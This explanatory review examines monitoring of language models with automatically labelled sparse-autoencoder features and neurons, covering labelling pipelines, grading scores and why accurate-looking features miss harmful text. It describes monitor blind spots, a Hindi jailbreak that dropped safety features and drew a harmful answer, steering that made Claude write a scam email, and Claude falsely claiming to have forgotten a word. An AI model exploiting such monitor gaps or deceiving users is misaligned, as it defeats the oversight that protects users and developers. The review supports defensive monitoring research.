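# Using automatically generated feature labels to monitor language models for harmful patterns

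## What a labelled feature is and how it could raise an alarm

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers who release one to the public want to know when it produces harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and when it misbehaves, for instance by lying to the person it works for. Many monitoring systems check the text that goes into and comes out of the model, while other methods examine the numbers the model computes in between. Researchers can split those numbers into thousands or millions of components, called features, and have another language model write a short description, or label, for each, such as "scam emails" or "security vulnerabilities in code". A developer could then find the features whose labels name a harm, track their values while the model runs, and raise an alarm when one gets too high.

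Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that developers may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because capable models do more of their work without putting it into words. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. This makes it more pressing to read a model's internals, but not necessarily through labelled features, since developers can also train small classifiers on examples to read the same numbers.

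### Tokens, layers, activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them. This list is the token's activation at that layer. Each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read.

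In this design, as Mallagundla and Patel (2026) explain in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. It is the same whether the model reads the token in a finished conversation or writes it. A developer can therefore build a monitor on stored conversations and run it unchanged on live ones, scoring each token as soon as it appears.

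Each layer contains a block called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, whose hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron computes one number per token, multiplies one fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, so most researchers moved from neurons to components learned from the activations, called features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined 50 random neurons and 50 random learned features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, and found the neurons much harder to interpret. For 82% of the learned features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so these features did not simply duplicate individual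 neurons.

The case against neurons has weakened since. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. How sparse the neurons are depends on the model. The single model behind Goodfire's figure needed only about 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen expert blocks on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same standard to 23 open models and found that even the largest Gemma 3 model needed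 21.5%. The dispute matters less for a monitor than it may seem, because a neuron and a learned feature each give one value per token and a language model can label either.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for learning features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. The full set is its dictionary. The first half of the network, the encoder, works out how strongly each feature is present. For an activation $x$, feature number $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$ and a single number $b_i$, its bias, and takes the value

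$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Anything below zero becomes zero, and the feature fires when its value is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these values. Each feature has its own direction $d_i$, and $c$ is a constant list:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a great many activations:

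$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes every feature that fires, in proportion to its value, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Templeton and colleagues used this form for Claude 3 Sonnet. The public Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which Mallagundla and Patel used, cut off weak values differently. They learn a separate threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero.

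The autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts. The method relies on two hypotheses. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second is that they fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. If both hold, giving each recurring concept its own feature should be an efficient way to rebuild activations from few parts.

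In a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and a feature labelled "scam emails" has weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias −1. The feature's value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1.0. If the developer has set the alarm threshold at 0.5, this token raises an alarm. An activation of (1, 1) gives 0.4, so the feature fires but doesn't raise an alarm. An activation of (1, 0) gives −0.4, which the encoder sets to zero.

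The same toy case shows how the penalty on firing can leave part of an activation out of the feature values. Suppose that the feature's decoder direction is also (0.6, 0.8) and that the constant $c$ is zero. The rebuilt activation is then (0.6, 0.8), which misses the true one by (1.4, 0.2), a squared error of 2. A second feature pointing exactly along that gap could close it by taking a value of about 1.41. With $\lambda$ at 1, letting it fire cuts the loss from 3.0 to about 2.4. With $\lambda$ at 3, it raises the loss from 5.0 to about 7.2, so the autoencoder achieves a lower loss by keeping the second feature at zero and leaving the error in place. A monitor that uses only feature values cannot detect the missing part of the activation.

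### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tried the method on small models. Templeton and colleagues applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, training three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at its middle layer, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features fired on the average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to about a third unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones.

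Among the features that did fire, the team found many that were clearly relevant to safety. These included features for security vulnerabilities in code, backdoors, scam emails, developing biological weapons, sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Several responded to a concept in more than one form. The backdoor feature, for example, fired on both discussions of software backdoors and pictures of hidden cameras, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

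The team then forced some features to high values and watched what the model wrote. With the vulnerability feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug, where it normally wrote a safe one. With the scam feature at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused. These results show that the features can influence behaviour in the direction their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence for monitoring, which depends on whether a feature comes on by itself at the right moments, not on what it does when an experimenter turns it up.

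Templeton and colleagues argue that a model that has read countless stories of betrayal will have features for betrayal, and that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are three different things. They write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be. They thought the more interesting question was when these features fire.

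### Measuring whether a feature fires at the right times

Two numbers describe how well a feature's firing matches its label. Specificity is the share of the feature's firings on which the labelled concept is present. Statisticians call this precision, and in medicine "specificity" means something else. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of cases of the concept on which the feature fires. A feature labelled "scam emails" that fires on one scam email in a hundred and on nothing else has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 1%.

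Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand firings of each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (a clean match). Strong firings nearly always matched the label, but weak ones matched less often. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team chose these four features because their meanings were simple, so the grades don't show how specific the average feature is, let alone one for deception. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. They settled for a basic check, in which the bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Later researchers measured sensitivity properly and got less reassuring results.

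A feature gives one value per token, so the developer needs a rule for combining these values into a decision about a whole response. A common rule is to take the highest value on any token, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also considers. The developer then sets a threshold for raising an alarm. A higher threshold keeps only strong activations, which tend to be more specific, but misses more of the real cases.

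The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. It has to be very low when harm is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the harmful conversations but also flags 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the conversations it flags are harmful.

### What labels offer that a probe does not

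The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on activations from examples marked as showing or not showing some property. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes its score as $w \cdot x + b$, which is the encoder's formula without the cut at zero. A probe's weights come from training on marked examples of the harm in question, whereas a feature's weights come from training to reconstruct activations in general, and the feature gets its meaning afterwards from its label.

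In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and they added almost no computation. A labelled feature can hardly use less computation than that. Its advantage, if it has one, is that a developer has less work to do beforehand.

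Templeton and colleagues argue that training a dictionary once yields millions of features, and that finding a suitable one usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe may need its own set of examples for every concept. They ran a prompt about the concept, listed the features that fired most strongly, and discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. They then used the labels to see quickly what each remaining feature was about. A developer with a list of fifty harms could search the same dictionary for all of them without assembling a set of examples for each.

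In a small comparison, the team also built a simple probe from the same few examples that had led them to each feature, by subtracting the activation for the harmless text from the activation for the text of interest. They could not tell what any of these probes responded to by reading the examples that activated it most strongly, and most of the probes failed to steer the model. This is weak evidence about probes built from thousands of examples, and the team left open whether the features' advantage would matter in practice.

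A dictionary can also contain features that nobody thought to look for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to "forget" a word, which a model of this kind cannot do, Claude replied that it had forgotten it. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the false answer, and when the team increased that feature's activation, Claude said that it still had the word. They count this in favour of dictionaries, since they would not have predicted that feature. The example also shows how a monitor built on labels could miss a relevant feature, because a developer who had searched the labels for "lying" or "deception" would not have chosen one about dilemmas.

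Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later described detecting harmful content from features as a "theorized use case" and noted that many of the expected benefits of features had yet to appear. By June 2026 the company's researchers had a working routine. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that they usually start from transcripts in which a model has behaved worryingly, rather than from a search of labels. They pick out the important features that fired there and can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. The practical problems they report are that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature values and that many of the features concern syntax or word choice.

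Their remedy was to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The strongest token-by-token features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what monitoring requires. However, the method delays detection, because the average is complete only when the turn is over.

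### Five premises

The case for using labelled features as alarms is a chain of claims, and each one can fail while the others hold.

1. **The activations carry the harmful pattern.** Something in the model's numbers must differ between the harmful case and similar harmless ones, at a layer that the monitor reads. There is some evidence for this in Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, which used linear probes to sort prompts into those that would and would not set off bad behaviour in models deliberately trained to hide it.

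2. **Some feature, or a small group of features, isolates the pattern.** A model can represent a concept for which the dictionary has no entry. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts fared worst. By their estimate, a concept that turns up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features before it gets one of its own. Several broader features can sometimes stand in together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City.

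3. **The label correctly describes what the feature responds to.** A language model typically writes the label after seeing a sample of texts on which the feature fires, and the sample may mislead it. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron that adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the Gospel writer and one about a program for cracking passwords called John the Ripper. Its automatic description does not mention John.

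4. **The feature fires on most real cases and on few others.** An accurate label does not guarantee this. A feature may fire only on scam emails and still miss most of them, or fire on every scam email and also on every article that warns against them.

5. **The alarm comes early enough to act on.** A feature's value is available as soon as the model processes a token, so the computation causes little delay. The open question is whether the pattern appears before the harmful text or action does, or only along with it.

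A probe works as a monitor only if the activations carry the harmful pattern and the probe detects it early and accurately enough. Monitoring with labelled features can also fail because the dictionary lacks the right feature or because the feature's label is wrong. Its advantage is that it does not require collecting examples of each harm.

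## How language models write and grade the labels

A developer searches a dictionary for harms by reading its labels, so a wrong label may lead the developer to pass over a useful feature or set an alarm on one that responds to something else. After a language model writes a label, another model, or another copy of the same one, grades the label by using it to predict where the feature fires in other texts. These grades are the main evidence for the third premise, that a feature's label correctly describes what the feature responds to.

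### The first attempt, on GPT-2's neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed the basic method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Given only that explanation and a passage, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers call this grading method simulation.

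OpenAI published explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Cammarata later wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

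A good score also did not guarantee that an explanation was right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the GPT-4 explanations to two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron fires on every text that refers to the stated concept and on no others, and the second checked whether the neuron carries the concept's influence on what the model does next. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second.

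### From passages to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues turned the method into an open-source pipeline for sparse autoencoders. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI, estimated that writing labels costs about $200 per million features.

The researchers first run the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, highlight the tokens on which it fired, and include the feature's activation value on each. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reads the 40 passages and writes a description of what they have in common.

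Rare features are a problem from the first step. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times in the sample, and 15% never fired. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. A feature for an uncommon harm may therefore get a label based on only a few passages, or none, unless the developer adds text about that harm to the sample.

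The passages are also short. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe features poorly when the features depend on longer stretches of text, and they left such features for later work. This limitation matters more for misconduct than for harmful content, because 32 tokens are enough to recognize a slur but not a lie that contradicts something from three pages earlier.

The label also depends on which passages the model is given. If it gets only those where the feature fires most strongly, it tends to write a short, specific label that fits them and fails on the rest. Passages from every level of strength may lead it to write a label too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues sampled at random from a wider set of firings and got labels that covered more of a feature's range but were sometimes less accurate on the strongest firings.

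### How two grades can disagree

Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this computation is unnecessary. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label is good if it helps a reader tell passages on which the feature fires from passages on which it doesn't. They propose several tests based on this idea that need less compute, of which detection and fuzzing are the most used.

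In detection, the grading model receives a label and a set of passages, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the grading model predicts whether the feature fires on the marked tokens.

Suppose a feature fires only on the word "your" in emails that try to trick people out of their bank details. One model might label it "the word 'your'", which leaves out the kind of email, while another might label it "emails that trick people into giving bank details", which leaves out the specific word.

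For detection, the grader gets five scam emails on which the feature fires and five harmless passages, two of which contain "your". With the first label, it picks out all five emails but also both passages containing "your", so it gets 8 out of 10 right. With the second label, it gets all 10 right.

For fuzzing, the grader gets ten scam emails, each with one word marked. The marked word is "your" in five of them and some other word, such as "click", in the rest. With the first label, the grader now scores 10 out of 10. The second label fits all ten emails equally well and doesn't specify a word, so the grader has to guess and scores about 5.

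A developer who wants to catch scams needs the second label and would never find the first by searching for "scam", but fuzzing alone would rank the first far ahead. Paulo and colleagues report more generally that labels that name the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common. They suggest using both scores. Fuzzing agrees with simulation more closely than their other tests do, so a high simulation score may have the same weakness.

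They also tried two tests that ask for no yes-or-no judgement. Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query and checks whether a small text-matching model ranks the firing passages above the others. Surprisal scoring checks whether a language model finds a passage easier to predict after reading the label. For a passage $x$, a label $z$ and a fixed dummy label $z_0$, it computes

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

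which should be larger for passages on which the feature fires. Surprisal agreed least with the other scores, and Paulo and colleagues think that their version of it could be better.

### A dictionary labelled for safety

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of labels for harmful content. The Alibaba-led team studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and covered four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror.

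They could not afford to label every feature in every candidate dictionary, so they looked for a way to choose a dictionary first. They prepared 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and a language model rewrote it to produce the other, leaving out the concept but keeping the rest of the wording as close as possible. For each feature they then computed

$$\text{freq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,(1 - D_i)$$

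where $n$ is the number of pairs in the domain, $C_i$ is 1 if the feature fires on the query with the concept in pair $i$, and $D_i$ is 1 if it fires on the rewritten one. The result is the share of pairs in which the feature fires on the first query only. A feature that responds to the concept should score high, and one that responds to the surrounding words should score near zero. The team counted the features above 0.25 in each dictionary.

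They mainly varied how many features may fire on a token. The table gives their results for dictionaries trained on the MLP output at layer 17.

| Features allowed to fire per token | Reconstruction error | Features above 0.25 | Safety features found | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.367 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.294 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.308 |
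| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.378 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | none |

The dictionary that rebuilt the activations almost perfectly had no usable safety features. Weng and colleagues' explanation is that safety topics take up a small part of what the model represents, and that dictionaries with more features firing at once assign fewer of them to that part. A developer who picks a dictionary by its reconstruction error, as a general-purpose user might, could end up with no safety features to monitor. The team preferred the setting with 200 features firing at once, which gave the most safety features and the finest distinctions among them, although its labels had the lowest average score in the table.

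Features became candidates for labelling if they passed two thresholds on the paired queries, one for specificity and one for sensitivity. Half of those queries contain the concept, but very few do in real traffic, so a feature's specificity will be much lower there than in this test. The texts used to write the labels came from a separate pool of 200,000, a quarter of them risky, which partly solves the problem of rare features. The finished set has 1,758 labelled features.

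The quality of the labels depended heavily on which model wrote them. With DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between predicted and real values was 0.325, and 80% of labels scored above 0.2, the level at which the team considers a feature interpretable by humans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.286 and QwQ-32B only 0.186. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. A correlation of 0.325 means that predictions from the label account for only about a tenth of the variation in the feature's values. That is poor for predicting the feature's value on each token, but it matters less for an alarm on whole conversations, since a label like the second one in the scam example would also score badly token by token.

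Weng and colleagues cut the cost of grading by 55% by splitting each query into eight segments and asking only whether the feature fires in each. The resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with token-by-token scores.

They also asked the model about the addresses of 20 pornographic websites and tracked three features related to adult content. One responded to what the site was, while the other two responded to the form of the address. None of them fired much on the address of OnlyFans, even though the model confidently classed it as an adult site. In another case, they put a request involving child sexual exploitation to the model in English and in Hindi. The model refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi, where one feature for sexual exploitation and trafficking fell from 0.47 to 0.18 and another from 0.62 to zero. A correct label doesn't help when a feature loses sensitivity like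 this, and here the features lost it in the same conversation in which the model failed to refuse.

All four domains are topics a text can be about. Weng and colleagues list deception and self-replication among the concerns their features do not yet cover.

### Why a high average score can mislead

Researchers using simulation usually test a label on the passages where the feature fires most strongly, mixed with random ones. This saves money but leaves out most of the weak and moderate firings, which match their labels less well, as Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet. How much this matters depends on the alarm threshold. The strongest examples are the right ones to test if the monitor reacts only to very strong firings, but if the developer lowers the threshold to catch more cases, the score no longer describes the firings that set off the alarm.

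Random passages also make the test too easy. Bills and colleagues noticed that many of their explanations were overly broad. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only after "don't" but be labeled "the word 'stop'". The label fits every firing, and random passages seldom contain the word, so the grader makes few mistakes. Only passages with "stop" in other phrases would expose the error. Similarly, a feature that responds to any urgent demand for payment could be labeled "scam emails" and pass a test against random web text, then raise false alarms on reminders from the electricity company. Paired queries like those of Weng and colleagues would catch this, but Weng and colleagues used them to choose features and graded the labels by simulation.

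Averages over a whole dictionary have a further problem, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out. The usual average counts every feature once, however often it fires. They imagine a dictionary in which a few features do all the work of rebuilding the activation and mean nothing to a human reader, while a great many others each respond to one particular pair of words. Nearly all the labels would be excellent, and they would explain almost nothing of what the model computes. Smith and colleagues propose to weight each feature's score $s_i$ by the share of tokens on which it fires, $p_i$:

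$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose 990 features score 0.9 and each fires on one token in 10,000, while 10 features score 0.1 and each fires on every second token. The plain average score is 0.89, but the average weighted by how often each feature fires is 0.12.

On real dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, plain averages showed no clear pattern, but weighted averages were generally lower in dictionaries where more features fire per token. Within a dictionary, the features that fired often tended to have worse labels. Smith and colleagues could remove most of the very frequent features by penalizing them in training, but they were not sure this was an improvement, because the autoencoder might have split each of them into several rarer features that are just as hard to interpret.

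The weighted average suits a researcher who wants to understand everything that fires on a typical token, but a developer building a monitor needs the score of the particular feature being monitored. A feature for planning a biological attack should fire on almost no tokens, so it has practically no weight in the weighted average, and it is only one of thousands of entries in the plain average.

The scores of particular features are the least stable part of the procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested two models, aiming for about 250 active features in each experiment, and changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of passages from it, the model that wrote the label, or the wording of the label. Across four collections, the smaller model's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But when they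 drew new passages from the same collection, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random sets would. The same was true of the top ten by simulation score. Labels could remain very similar while their scores changed a lot, so comparing labels between runs would not have revealed the problem.

Rewording a label made little difference to detection and simulation scores but changed fuzzing scores substantially, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing on its own. Their samples were small. Each collection had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only about 32 times. More text would probably make the scores more stable. Even then, a developer choosing a dozen features for alarms should grade each on several fresh samples, since a feature may rank highly in one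 run by luck.

A convincing label may also be meaningless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They point out that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For labels, an obvious test is to run the same pipeline on an untrained network and measure how much better the trained network's labels score.

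### What makes a feature fire and what it does

The labels discussed so far describe the text on which a feature fires. A label can also describe what the feature does to the model's output, and the two descriptions may have little in common.

One neuron adds "John" for both a Gospel writer and a password-cracking program. A description of what triggers it has to cover two unrelated subjects, while a description of its effect needs only the word "John", which its automatic description leaves out. According to Shone and Dunlap, the neuron adds "John" when its value is negative, so a monitor that checks only for values above zero would miss this effect.

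Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 2 9B. It makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the texts on which it fires have no simple description, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6. They call such components output features, and they have a separate test for them. They force the feature to be active while the model writes, and then check whether a second model finds the label $z$ more likely after reading the altered text than after reading normal text:

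$$S = \text{average of } \big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

They compare features only at equal intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat the same few words, and such output is easy to describe. They expect output labels to become more useful as models improve. Explaining what makes a feature fire requires retracing the computation that leads up to it, which may be too hard in a very capable model even if the feature's effect on the output stays simple.

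A developer trying to predict when a model will write malicious code might do better with labels that describe how a feature affects the output than with labels that describe what activates it. But a label of the first kind only weakly indicates when the effect is harmful. For example, a neuron that promotes the word "attack" may do so in both malware instructions and chess commentary.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which suggests that one label of a neuron's effect is usually enough. Facts were more spread out, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. If harmful knowledge works the same way, an alarm may need to track a group of neurons.

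### Labelling neurons directly

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reported that autoencoder features were much more interpretable than neurons in a large comparison, even when the comparison counted only the most active neurons. If this is wrong, a developer could use neurons instead, which would avoid the cost of training an autoencoder and the risk of missing concepts that it fails to learn.

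In October 2026, Cammarata, who had started the GPT-2 labelling project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argued that it is wrong. Neurons in recent models can take large negative values as well as positive ones, so Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of a single pattern. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing.

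In their November companion paper, Tigges and colleagues tested the labels themselves on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a second test, the researchers removed a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then substituted values guessed from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

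These results are far better than those for GPT-2, and the second test is stricter than a correlation because the guessed values must work inside the model. However, the 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test, so a developer cannot infer from it whether a description can separate a scam from an article about scams. The precision also applies only to strong firings, and Tigges and colleagues find that weaker ones are harder to describe.

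inneratom-ai replied on another point, the number of neurons that a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, which needs 37.9%. But it has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs on each token is about 286,000, against about 14,000 in the smallest. The count rose with size in all four families of ordinary models, those without separate expert blocks, though in one of them only 1.4-fold. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% covers only the expert blocks that its model chooses for each token. It leaves out a block that is active on every token, and with that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

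Nobody can read 286,000 labels for every token, so the reply weakens the hope of following everything a large model does. It matters less for an alarm on a few chosen neurons, which needs only those labels to be right. Shone and Dunlap have tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in this way. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on, and calls for the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and other unusual text. This question is more pressing for such alarms, because people who want to get past a monitor will send it that kind of input.

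## Why a feature with an accurate label can stay silent

The passages used to generate a feature's label, and the random text used in the usual grading test, seldom include harmful texts on which the feature stays at zero, which are the texts that matter most for monitoring.

Suppose a feature fires on 200 of every 1,000 scam emails and on nothing else. The labelling model is given 40 passages where the feature fires, all from scams, and produces the label "scam emails". A grader then uses the label to distinguish passages where the feature fires from random web text. The missed scam emails can lower the label's score only if some appear in the random text. If one passage in 10,000 is a scam email, a sample of 100 random passages includes a missed one less than 1% of the time. The label therefore gets a near-perfect score, although the feature has 100% specificity but only 20% sensitivity.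 To measure the sensitivity, a researcher has to collect scam emails without using the feature to find them.

### Searching for the concept

In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) re-examined the four Claude 3 Sonnet features that Templeton and colleagues had graded for specificity. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of ordinary text from 0 to 10 for relevance to the labelled concept. There were too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions) stayed at zero on most of the snippets that contained their concept, including highly relevant ones. For example, the brain-sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, which was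 rated 10 for neuroscience.

These preliminary results may mean that the feature is insensitive or that its label is too broad. The brain-sciences feature fires most strongly on discussion of neuroscience books and courses, so it may not respond to a research abstract. A developer who trusted the label would miss the passage in either case, but would need a different feature if this one is insensitive and a better label if the current one is too broad.

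### Generating texts that should make a feature fire

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by not using labels. They ran 2 million tokens of text through a model and, for each feature, collected the 10 passages on which it fired most strongly and 5 more drawn at random, with stronger firings more likely to be chosen. Each passage contained the token on which the feature fired and the 10 tokens on each side. They then gave GPT-4.1-mini the 15 passages and told it to write 10 new ones, keeping what the originals had in common and changing only what differed among them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

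In early trials, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated description of the feature, but the texts it wrote with the description triggered the feature less often. After reading samples, they attributed this to descriptions that are sometimes too general and imprecise. This is a problem for a developer who has little besides the labels to guide a search of a feature dictionary.

Tian and colleagues studied only some features. They dropped any feature that fired on fewer than 15 passages in the 2 million tokens, which removed the rare ones. They also dropped any feature that fired on less than 90% of its own passages after the researchers shortened them, because the shortening alone would make a feature that needs a long context look insensitive. The filtering excluded 51% of features in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 79% in dictionaries of about a million.

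Tian and colleagues' 90% rule also raised average sensitivity across 112 smaller dictionaries from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the low scores it removed were artefacts of short passages, but a developer can't assume that all of them were.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 survived the filters. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, high enough that a developer would normally trust the label. Most of them did well on sensitivity, but 82 (about 6%) scored 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) scored 0.2 or less. A developer who picked 50 of these 1,347 features at random for alarms should expect about three to miss at least half of the texts that most resemble their own examples. The interpretability score is little help in spotting them, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

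Eight of the well-labelled features had a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues note that three of these may be false results, because the generated passages began with the words that should have triggered the feature, leaving the model no earlier context.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written texts that didn't fit the features, human annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's original passages, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to trigger their feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the originals and only one "unrelated". They rated 83% of real passages that had triggered the feature "indistinguishable". They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature "unrelated" or "weakly related", so they were not approving everything. The sample is small, but it supports the view that the features failed to respond to suitable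 texts.

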